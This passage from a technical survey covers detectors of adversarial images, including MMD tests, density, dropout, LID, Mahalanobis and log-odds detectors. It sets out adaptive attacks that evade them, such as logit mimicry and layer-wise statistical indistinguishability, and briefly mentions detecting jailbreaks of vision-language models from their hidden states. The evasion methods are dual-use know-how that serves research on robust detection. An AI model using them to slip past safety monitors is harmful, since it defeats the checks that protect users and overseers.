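| Saliency-map attack (about 20 pixels) | 0.140 |
| Fast gradient sign, budget 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 |
| Support-vector attack, budget 0.25 | 0.524 |
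| Fast gradient sign, budget 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 |

Blurring, which is not an attack, moves the images further from the training data than any of the attacks do. The decision-tree attack leaves them as close to it as untouched images are. The MMD on pixels therefore mostly measures how much the pixels changed. The largest gradient-sign budget here is about nine times the usual 8/255.

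The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so it should do well against this test. The test found no significant difference between adversarial and natural images with 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. Because the attack succeeded without taking the detector into account, Carlini and Wagner did not need an adaptive one. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks evade their method, but add that such attacks take more computation.

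Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and saw the test fail again, but they attributed the failure to how earlier researchers had applied it. Those researchers had used a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, which measures similarity between photographs poorly, and had not tuned its bandwidth. Shuffling also assumes that the images are independent, so if an attacker makes four adversarial images from each natural one, the false-alarm rate can rise above 5%. Gao and colleagues instead computed similarity from the classifier's internal features, tuned the kernel on part of the suspect set, and replaced the shuffle with a resampling method that allows for dependence. Their test detected sets of 500 images from six attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, more often than any valid test they compared it with.

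Gao and colleagues also tried to evade the test by using PGD to lower the test statistic while fooling the classifier. Only 61.34% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected the image sets. The attack targeted a version of the statistic with fixed parameters, because the defender tunes the real kernel only after the images arrive. An attacker could simulate that tuning, but the researchers did not try this.

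More recent results show how much the choice of statistic matters. One component of *USAD*, which measures how widely a batch's internal features spread, flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images made with ordinary PGD at a budget of 4/255. When the attacker also minimised that statistic, the component flagged 18.6% of batches of ten and 61.4% of batches of 50. The full test, which also measures how the features respond to random noise, flagged 81.8% of batches of ten under attack and every batch of 30 or more. The detector's developers designed these attacks, so a stronger one may exist.

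An attacker can also send fewer adversarial images. When 40 of the 50 images in a batch were natural, the full test flagged only 35% of batches, compared with 3.8% of wholly natural ones. The spread component alone flagged 77.8%, but the adaptive attack suppressed that component most. Batch tests have improved since 2017. They are useful for detecting a sustained attack on a service, but much less useful against an attacker who needs only one wrong answer.

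### Principal components and the margin of an MNIST digit

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a statistic, based on principal component analysis, that works on one image at a time. The analysis finds patterns of pixel values, called components, and ranks them by how much the training images vary along them. In a collection of photographs, the first components might capture overall brightness, or a light top and a dark bottom. The last ones capture combinations of pixels that hardly vary across the collection.

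Each image has a coefficient for every component, which states how much of that pattern it contains. Hendrycks and Gimpel *whitened* the coefficients, which means dividing each one by its standard deviation in the training data:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}U^{\top}x.$$

The columns of $U$ are the components, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of their variances. The score is the variance of the last whitened coefficients, $\mathrm{Var}(z_{700},\dots,z_{784})$ on MNIST, and a high score suggests an attack.

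The published AUROC was 1.00 for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on the reduced ImageNet. On MNIST, every gradient-sign image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the mean for natural images.

Carlini and Wagner attribute this number to the way MNIST was constructed. Each digit is centred in its frame, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly 0. The last components are concentrated on these border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, which greatly magnifies any change to the border, so the detector mostly responds to whether those pixels have been altered. If a component's standard deviation is $10^{-12}$, for example, a change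 of 0.04 along it becomes $4\times10^{10}$.

The detector catches the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST if the attacker doesn't know about it, but the signal it relies on comes from the layout of MNIST images, which don't fill their frames as photographs do. When Carlini and Wagner repeated their comparison on the photographs in CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

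That conflicts with the AUROC of 0.928 that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on the same dataset, most likely because the attacks differed. Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack moved in steps of 1/255, and they kept only images that the classifier assigned to a random target class with more than 50% probability, whereas Carlini and Wagner looked for the nearest image with the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner also did not rerun exactly the same detector, because they compared the average size of each coefficient, not the variance of the whitened coefficients.

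Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector. They added two penalties to the attack's loss, which grow without limit as an image's score approaches one standard deviation above or below the mean for natural images. With these penalties, the attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that giving adversarial images a typical score appears difficult.

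The attack probably failed because of how it searched. On MNIST, one step of 1/255 that touches a border pixel already throws the score far outside the permitted range. Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by choosing different variables. If $U_k$ holds the first $k$ components, the attacker can write the altered image as

$$x'=x+U_k w$$

and optimise over $w$. The later coefficients then keep the values they had in the natural image, so a detector that looks only at those coefficients has nothing to detect.

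This works only if an attacker can fool a classifier by changing the leading components alone. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a related defence by Bhagoji and colleagues, which gives the classifier only the first $K$ components. They attacked 26 such networks, with $K$ between 9 and 784. The hardest to fool used 25 components. Fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that used all 784, but still less than fooling almost any ordinary convolutional network. They also found that projecting images onto the leading components before passing them to a convolutional network made it no more robust than an undefended one.

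### Density in the last hidden layer

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) describes the other two detectors, which examine the network's response instead of the pixels. Both rely on the idea that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and that an attack pushes an image off it. This shift should be easier to measure in the last hidden layer than in the pixels, because that layer arranges images by their content.

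Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of responses in that layer and $X_t$ the training images of the class $t$ that the classifier predicts for $x$. The detector estimates how densely the training images surround the new one:

$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The detector rejects $x$ if its density $K(x)$ falls below a threshold. Suppose the class has three training images, at distances of $0.5\sigma$, $\sigma$ and $2\sigma$ from the new image. Their terms are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, and the density is 0.39. Another image, at distances of $2\sigma$, $2.5\sigma$ and $3\sigma$ from the same training images, has a density of 0.007.

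Carlini and Wagner print this formula without the minus sign that Feinman and colleagues include in the exponent. Without the sign, the score rises with distance, so the strangest images score as the most natural.

Feinman and colleagues compared each adversarial image with its original to see whether density behaved as they expected. They did the same for uncertainty measured with dropout, the basis of their other detector. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

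| Attack | Density fell | Uncertainty rose |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Iterative, stopping at the first wrong label | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| Iterative, continuing well past it | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| Saliency map | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 version | 92.4% | 92.9% |

A simple classifier that combined the two scores had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The natural images included some with random noise, which makes the task harder and the result more convincing.

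The L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack changes as few pixels as possible, but may change those pixels a great deal. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which keeps the overall change small, and found almost the reverse on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than its original. For each of those pairs, any threshold that rejects the adversarial image also rejects the original, so the detector can't work on them. The two groups used different networks, which may explain some of the difference. But lower density isn't a general property of adversarial images if it holds for 92% of those made by the L0 attack and fails for 80% of those made by the L2 attack.

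On MNIST the detector did catch the L2 attack when the attacker was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a penalty for low density,

$$\ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log K(x')-m,\;0\big),$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The penalty reaches zero once the altered image looks at least as typical as the median training image. The second of the attack's two phases started from an image that already fooled the classifier and minimised

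$$\|x-x'\|_2^2+c\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big).$$

This evaded the detector on MNIST, but the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is roughly 35 brightness levels per pixel. People begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit at that size, so the detector did make the attack easier to notice. Carlini and Wagner suspect that the detector behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

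The attacker doesn't need the defender's data either. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated density in their attack from 100 randomly chosen training images, fewer than 5% of the total. They then gave the defender 95% of the training set and the attacker the remaining 5%, and the attack still succeeded at the same distortion.

### Uncertainty under dropout

Developers usually apply dropout only during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on afterwards and ran each image through the network many times. If $F_r(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities on run $r$ of $L$, the uncertainty is

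$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2.$$

The uncertainty is the variance of each class's probability across runs, summed over the classes. Suppose two runs on a two-class problem give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The squared lengths of these vectors are 0.82 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.66. The average vector is (0.7, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.58, so the uncertainty is 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08. If every run gives the same probabilities, the uncertainty is zero. The detector rejects an image whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that switching off different neurons changes the labels of adversarial images but not of natural ones.

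In Feinman and colleagues' comparison, the iterative attack that continued well past the first wrong label raised the network's uncertainty for only 4.0% of CIFAR-10 images, even though it was not designed to evade the detector. The longer search had moved the images away from the boundary between classes to a region where the network consistently gave the wrong answer. Density fell for nearly all of these images, so the combined detector still caught most of them, but the result showed attackers that they could lower uncertainty.

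Carlini and Wagner found that, on MNIST with a threshold of 0.02, the dropout detector caught 96% of images from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks, with a false positive rate below 1%. The detector caught 75% of images from their own attack on MNIST, and 95% on CIFAR-10, when the attacker was unaware of it. None of the other three detectors did well on CIFAR-10 against this attack.

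The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, but their second succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first, the detector would have appeared partly robust to an attacker with full knowledge of it.

Evasion required larger changes to the images, though. The mean distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distortion is still only about 5 brightness levels per colour value, and Carlini and Wagner could not see the difference.

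Evading dropout takes more distortion because the attack must fool the network under nearly every random setting. This is close to making an adversarial example that transfers to an unknown network, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion. On MNIST, 90% of the images made this way for one network also fooled another trained on different data, and 15% more distortion raised this to 98%. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences in their survey that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for later work.

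### Describing the attack instead of the image

A statistic that separates natural images from the output of one attack may not detect other adversarial images. By definition, an adversarial image only has to be close to a natural one and get the wrong label, so it need not have marks in the image margin, a low density or an unstable prediction. Where these traces appear, they come from the way a particular attack searches, and a different search can avoid them.

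Weak attacks leave the most statistical traces. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, whether or not the change helps fool the classifier, and this is enough to disturb almost any statistic. Its inventors used it to show that neural networks behave largely like linear functions, and Carlini and Wagner point out that it was not designed to produce good adversarial images. A detector tested only against this method may have learned to recognise unnecessary changes. In Carlini and Wagner's survey, six of the ten defences did significantly worse than their developers had believed when an attacker who was unaware of the defence used a stronger attack.

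Training on adversarial images doesn't remove the difficulty. After their batch test, Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for adversarial inputs to a classifier so that it could reject single images. When they trained it on gradient-sign images from MNIST, it put at least 99.7% of new ones in the extra class, but only 9.63% of images from the saliency-map attack. When they trained it on saliency-map images instead, it caught between 77% and 99.6% of gradient-sign images, depending on the budget. Detectors may well generalise from subtle changes to crude ones, but not necessarily the other way round.

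Training on a stronger attack didn't protect this kind of classifier either. Carlini and Wagner trained one on their own attack, then attacked it directly and succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.26. They had also succeeded every time against Gong and colleagues' detector.

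## Do tests on logits and hidden layers hold up better?

The density and dropout detectors each reduce the network's response to one fairly crude quantity, so a better description of that response might still separate natural images from adversarial ones. Three detectors from 2018 and 2019 take this approach. The first estimates how an image's neighbours are spread around it in the hidden layers. The second measures how far the image's features are from those typical of each class. The third adds noise to the image and measures how the logits change.

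### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so you can work out the dimension from the rate of growth. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to data by counting neighbouring images instead of measuring volume. An image has high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) when the number of neighbours grows quickly with distance, so that most of them lie near the outer edge of its neighbourhood.

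Let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be the distances, in one layer of the network, from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a sample of training images. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose an image has four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms are −0.69, −0.36, −0.11 and 0, with a mean of −0.29, so the estimate is about 3.5. If the distances are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 instead, the mean is −0.095 and the estimate is about 10.5.

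LID should be high for adversarial images because, as with the density detector, an attack is assumed to push an image slightly off the surface on which similar natural images lie. Such surfaces have few dimensions, whereas an attack can change every pixel value separately. The altered image's neighbours then tend to come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. In an example drawn by Ma and colleagues, LID separates a natural point from an adversarial one, even though both have the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same kernel density. The estimated dimensions are 1.53 for the natural point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

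Ma and colleagues' detector computes LID at many layers and trains a classifier on the results for natural, noisy and adversarial images. It can work with samples of only 100 training images and 20 neighbours. They presented it mainly as a way to study adversarial images rather than purely as a defence, and used the attacks at their default settings.

They also tried an adaptive attack, which failed. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that an attacker doesn't need one. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean test images. This is probably because such an image lies well inside the region of the wrong class, where most of its neighbours belong to that class. The dropout detector failed on images from a longer search for much the same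 reason. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was also ineffective when the attacker had made the adversarial examples on a different network.

### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Kernel density and LID rely on Euclidean distance, which weights all directions in a hidden layer equally. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural images vary little.

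Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of responses in a layer, $\mu_c$ its mean over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix that describes how responses vary around their class means. All classes share one $\Sigma$. The score is

$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

which is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean. The detector rejects images with a low score.

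Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The positive off-diagonal entry means the two responses tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the mean for "frog" is (0, 0) and the mean for "truck" is (6, 6). Images with responses (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the frog mean in Euclidean distance.

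For the first image, multiplying (2, 2) by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (2/3, 2/3), and the dot product with (2, 2) is 8/3, or about 2.67. For the second, $\Sigma^{-1}$ leaves (2, −2) unchanged, and the squared distance is 8. The truck mean is further from both images, at squared distances of 10.67 and 32, so the scores are −2.67 and −8. A detector with a threshold of −6 accepts the first image and rejects the second, because in the second one response went up while the other went down.

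Lee and colleagues chose Gaussian distributions because of their link to the softmax. If the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities given the features have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But the features of a softmax network need not be Gaussian. As indirect support, they found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance matched the softmax's accuracy.

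The full detector computes $M$ at several layers and adds up the scores using weights learned from adversarial examples. Before scoring, it shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises $M$, which helps separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. The table gives AUROCs for a residual network on CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first figure is for a detector trained on the attack it faces, and the second is for one trained only on the fast gradient sign method. The DeepFool attack looks for the shortest path to a decision boundary.

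| Detector | Iterative gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and softmax confidence | 0.823 / 0.162 | 0.811 / 0.768 | 0.559 / 0.563 |
| LID | 0.963 / 0.954 | 0.885 / 0.719 | 0.822 / 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.996 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.781 | 0.958 / 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the three throughout, and its performance fell little when the attack changed, except on DeepFool. In their introduction, Lee and colleagues describe the improvement on the Carlini–Wagner attack, from 82.9% to 95.8%, as a rise in the detection rate at a fixed threshold, but their results table gives 95.8% as an AUROC, which is a weaker claim.

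All the attacks in these tests target only the classifier. The comparison therefore shows that the Mahalanobis distance describes the output of known attacks well, but it does not test whether an attacker could evade detection by including $M$ in the loss. Every step in computing the score is differentiable, so nothing obvious prevents such an attack.

### Log-odds under noise

The third detector compares the logits of an image with those of noisy copies of it. Let $y$ be the class the classifier predicts, $i$ any other class, and $\eta$ random noise. The log-odds between the classes are $Z_i(x)-Z_y(x)$. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured their average change when noise is added:

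$$g_{y,i}(x)=E_\eta\big[Z_i(x+\eta)-Z_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[Z_i(x)-Z_y(x)\big].$$

This is the amount by which the predicted class's lead over class $i$ shrinks. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test standardises each change with the mean $\mu_{y,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,i}$ for natural images,

$$\bar g_{y,i}(x)=\frac{g_{y,i}(x)-\mu_{y,i}}{\sigma_{y,i}},$$

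and rejects the image if $\bar g_{y,i}(x)\ge\tau_{y,i}$ for any class $i$.

Suppose the classifier labels a natural image "truck", and the lead of the "truck" logit over the "frog" logit falls from 7.0 to 6.5 under noise, a change of 0.5. For an altered picture of a frog, also labelled "truck", the lead falls from 30 to 22, a change of 8. If the change has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 across natural images, the standardised scores are 0 and 15, and any reasonable threshold separates them.

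The test is based on the assumption that an adversarial change is finely tuned to one image, so random noise partly undoes it and moves the logits back towards the true class. Roth and colleagues found support for this on CIFAR-10. An adversarial image was typically more than ten times closer to its original than to any other image in the data. As noise increased, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other rival class, but it never became the largest, so adding noise exposed the attack without by itself restoring the correct label. Adversarial images were also farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images, with a mean L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27.

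Against PGD with a budget of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial images on the best CIFAR-10 network and rejected 0.2% of natural ones. The class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most also serves as a guess at the true label. A second classifier trained on these scores labelled 92.7% of the attacked images correctly.

Roth and colleagues did evaluate their test against an informed attacker. They used the method Carlini and Wagner had used against the dropout detector, averaging the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the wrong label would survive the noise. Their test still caught 71.4% of the images at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They compared this with the dropout detector, which had caught only 2% in a similar setting.

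### Why the informed attack failed

Tramèr and colleagues explained that result by splitting the change in the log-odds into two parts:

$$g_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{E_\eta\big[Z_i(x+\eta)-Z_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{\big[Z_y(x)-Z_i(x)\big]}_{s_2}.$$

The second part, $s_2$, is the predicted class's lead on the image itself, and $-s_1$ is its lead under noise. The numbers below are invented, and the first and third rows repeat the truck and frog images above.

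| Image labelled "truck" | Lead ($s_2$) | Lead under noise ($-s_1$) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural truck | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 0.1 | −2.0 | 2.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Logits matched to a natural truck | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack with no confidence margin stops close to the boundary, where noise easily changes the label. PGD keeps increasing the wrong label's lead over the other classes because a larger lead lowers its loss. Roth and colleagues averaged over noise, which makes the wrong label more stable, but they kept the wrong objective, so the attack still produces an abnormally large lead that can fall sharply when noise is added. The dropout detector only required the network to answer consistently, whereas the log-odds test also catches images on which the network is too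 confident.

The remedy is to stop maximising the lead. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This is a form of feature matching, in which the attacker copies the network's response to a natural image instead of only aiming for a label. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The test caught 17% of the images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this objective over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%, lower than the rate for natural images.

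### The logit mimicry attack

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently developed nearly the same attack. In three steps, they copied the average for a class rather than one image.

1. Take natural images that the classifier assigns to class $t$ and average their logits. Call the result $h_t$.
2. Add noise to the same images and average the logits again. Call this $h'_t$.
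3. Use PGD to minimise $0.25\,\|Z(x')-h_t\|_2+0.75\,\|Z(x'+\eta)-h'_t\|_2$ within the budget.

The first term gives the altered image the usual logits for class $t$, and the second makes those logits respond to noise in the usual way.

Before attacking the detector, they also strengthened it by replacing the fixed formula with a small neural network. They trained the network on the clean logits and the average noisy logits so that it could learn any irregularity in them. The table gives true positive rates on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%, with an attack budget of 8/255 and a noise standard deviation of about 13 brightness levels. All three attacks use PGD, and the first two use the Carlini–Wagner loss at high confidence.

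| Attack | Log-odds test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

These were the highest detection rates for mimicry across the four noise levels that Hosseini and colleagues tried. At two of those levels, the log-odds test detected no mimicry images. Over 99% of the mimicry images fooled the classifier. Both detectors rejected natural images more often than mimicry images, probably because natural images vary around their class average while the attack targets that average directly.

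Judged by the middle row alone, the trained network would look like a robust detector.

### Retraining the detector on the attacker's outputs

To counter the attack, Hosseini and colleagues trained the detector on mimicry images. It then caught 62.7% of fresh mimicry images at a false positive rate of 5%. The attack had therefore left a detectable trace, perhaps because its logits were too close to average.

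They then added the new detector's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "natural") to the mimicry loss. Detection fell to 1.7%, and every image still fooled the classifier.

Finally, they repeated the exchange for 25 rounds, each time attacking the current detector and then training it for five passes on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 natural ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images, up from 62.7%, but only 2.9% of the images from a new attack on the final detector itself.

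Retraining trained the detector to recognise images from earlier rounds, but once it is finished, the attacker can search for new images that it accepts. Metzen and colleagues had more success training their detector against joint attacks, but they let the attacker change each pixel by at most one brightness level, not eight.

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but their experiments support this only for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and a small detector. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the attack may be harder on an adversarially trained network, where it is difficult to alter an image so that its logits match those of another class. They left open how well the log-odds test would work on such a network.

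### Copying the response of every layer

An attack on the logits can still produce unusual activations in the hidden layers, so a defender could test those instead. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) introduces the statistical indistinguishability attack to counter this defence. The attack alters a set of images together so that, as a group, they resemble natural images at every layer.

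The attacker starts with natural images $X_0=\{x_1,\dots,x_m\}$, a target class $T_j$ for each, and a "guide set" $X_g$ of other natural images that the network already assigns to those target classes. The attack looks for a set of changes $\Delta=\{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m\}$ that minimises

$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MMD}_i\big(X_g,\;X_0+\Delta\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(x_j+\Delta_j,\;T_j\big).$$

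The first sum applies the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two sets of images, to the responses of each of the network's $N$ layers. The second is the ordinary classifier loss. Grosse and colleagues used the same measure for detection, but here the attacker includes it in the loss and minimises it with PGD.

The weight $\gamma$ controls the balance between fooling the classifier and evading the test. On a CIFAR-10 network with $\gamma=1$, every image fooled the classifier, but the test by Gao and colleagues caught 20% of sets of 300 images. With $\gamma=32$, 97% of the images fooled the classifier and the test caught 6% of sets, about its false-alarm rate. With $\gamma=128$, the test caught almost no sets, but only 58% of the images still fooled the classifier.

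### Why one layer is not enough

Kaya and colleagues first applied the attack only to the last hidden layer. This defeated the test by Gao and colleagues, who examine that layer and had reported that their test was secure against their own adaptive attack. But tests on earlier layers, up to about the 14th of 17, still detected between 80% and 100% of sets of 100 images. When Kaya and colleagues attacked the fifth layer instead, detection there fell to 3%, while a test on the 14th still detected every set.

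Different layers extract different features, so images that are similar at one layer may not be similar at another. Kaya and colleagues measured how far each picture of a ship was from pictures of horses at different layers. The rank correlation of these distances was 0.77 between layers 2 and 5, but only 0.16 between layers 2 and 14.

Feature matching is also limited because an attacker who copies a single natural image may get close to it at one layer but stay far from it at the others. It fools many detectors of single inputs, but tests at most of the layers still caught over 60% of sets of 100 such images. The new attack lets an altered image resemble one group of natural images in an early layer and a different group in a late one, rather than a single image throughout, as long as the whole set of altered images looks natural at each layer.

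### Results against detectors of sets

When its loss included all layers, the attack fooled the classifiers at least 94% of the time across three network designs and two datasets. No test at any single layer caught more than 9% of sets, even with 300 images per set. The test by Gao and colleagues caught at most 6%, except on one CIFAR-10 network, where it caught 28% of the largest sets. Against standard attacks, Gao's test had caught every set with only 30 to 50 images per set.

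A very large sample helped the defender. With 1,000 altered images for tuning and 1,000 for testing, the test by Gao and colleagues caught 78% of sets at a false positive rate of 4%. Keeping the network secret also helped. When Kaya and colleagues made the images on one network and sent them to another of the same design, only 46% fooled the classifier, and the test on the most sensitive layer caught 84% of sets of 100 images.

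The third was adversarial training, which partly addresses the question that Tramèr and colleagues left open. On an adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with a budget of 0.03, and the test detected 37% of sets of 300. Increasing the budget to 0.07 raised the success rate to 82% but detection only to 46%. The classifier's robustness made the attack easier to detect, though the test still missed more than half of the sets.

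### Results against detectors of single inputs

Kaya and colleagues then tested the same images, unchanged, on four detectors that judge one image at a time. One is the density detector by Feinman and colleagues. Another, I-Defender, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the last hidden layer for each class, so it is the most similar of the four to the Mahalanobis detector. A third, JTLA, combines nearest-neighbour statistics from all layers.

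The table gives the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of adversarial images, so lower is better for the defender. A detector that guesses at random scores 95%. The partial AUROC covers only thresholds with a false positive rate below 20%, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | False positives, PGD | False positives, new attack | Partial AUROC, PGD | Partial AUROC, new attack |
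|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Log-odds | 56% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

None of the four detectors would be usable, because catching 95% of the attacks would mean rejecting at least 88% of natural images. But the partial AUROCs show that all except the density detector retain some signal. The log-odds test retained the most, even though the logit-matching attacks had removed all of its signal. So a general attack is convenient for a first evaluation, but it can be weaker than one built for a particular detector.

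The log-odds test did far worse here against ordinary PGD than Roth and colleagues had reported, and JTLA was already weak before the new attack. The drop in the table therefore measures the attack's effect less clearly for these two than for the density detector.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors use signals from other parts of the network. *GradID* (2025) also uses intrinsic dimension, but measures it on the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Its hypothesis, the reverse of the one behind LID, is that adversarial inputs lie where the loss is sharply curved, which should force their gradients into *fewer* dimensions than those of natural inputs. An attacker who wants to control this statistic has to differentiate through a gradient, which is possible but takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong. A failed attack on such a detector would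 therefore be weak evidence that it is secure.

Two others use vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* records where an image lies relative to many directions in the space that images and descriptions share, then measures how far this profile departs from those of clean training images. *HiddenDetect* (2025) detects jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with a harmful request, by comparing the model's hidden states with a direction associated with refusal. Jailbreaks need not be small alterations of an existing input. In the model it examines, harmful and harmless requests separate most clearly in layers 22 to 24.

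LID and the log-odds test also showed good separation on existing attacks before anyone built attacks that copied the statistics they measure. A convincing evaluation of these three newer detectors would need to measure their detection rates under an attack whose loss includes the detector's own score.

Some recent work does test detectors against attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector together. *GraphRectify*, which transfers a detector based on internal representations from one network to another, uses such attacks in its final evaluation. The adaptive tests in *A Few Large Shifts* and *USAD* also included the detector's score in the attack's loss, and the batch test in *USAD* still caught most batches of ten. These results are encouraging, but they come from attacks by the detectors' own developers. So did the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues reported, which fell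 to zero once others changed the attack's objective.

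## Can a detector rely on how well an input can be reconstructed?

In statistical detectors, developers chose in advance which property of an image or of a network's response to measure, and attackers then learned to imitate that property. A reconstruction-based detector depends less on such a choice because it uses a network trained to reconstruct natural images. If the network reconstructs an input poorly, the detector treats the input as unnatural.

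### Autoencoders and the manifold

The copying network is usually an autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a hidden representation, and its decoder turns that representation back into an image. Training minimises the average difference between natural images and their copies. If the hidden representation holds fewer numbers than the image, it can't represent every possible image exactly, so the network has to learn what natural images have in common.

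The argument for using an autoencoder as a detector rests on the manifold idea behind the density detector. An MNIST picture of the digit 1 has 784 pixel values, but a few quantities, such as slant, thickness and position, account for most of the variation among 1s. Pictures of 1s therefore lie near a surface with only a few dimensions. An autoencoder trained on natural images should move any input to a nearby point on that surface. A natural image hardly moves because it is already close to the surface, while an image that an attack has pushed off the surface should move further.

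Meng and Chen (2017) turned this argument into a defence called MagNet. They suggest two reasons why a classifier mislabels an adversarial image. The image may be far from the surface, where the classifier should reject it but has no way to, or just off the surface, where the classifier generalises poorly. MagNet rejects images of the first kind and tries to repair the others.

### How MagNet works

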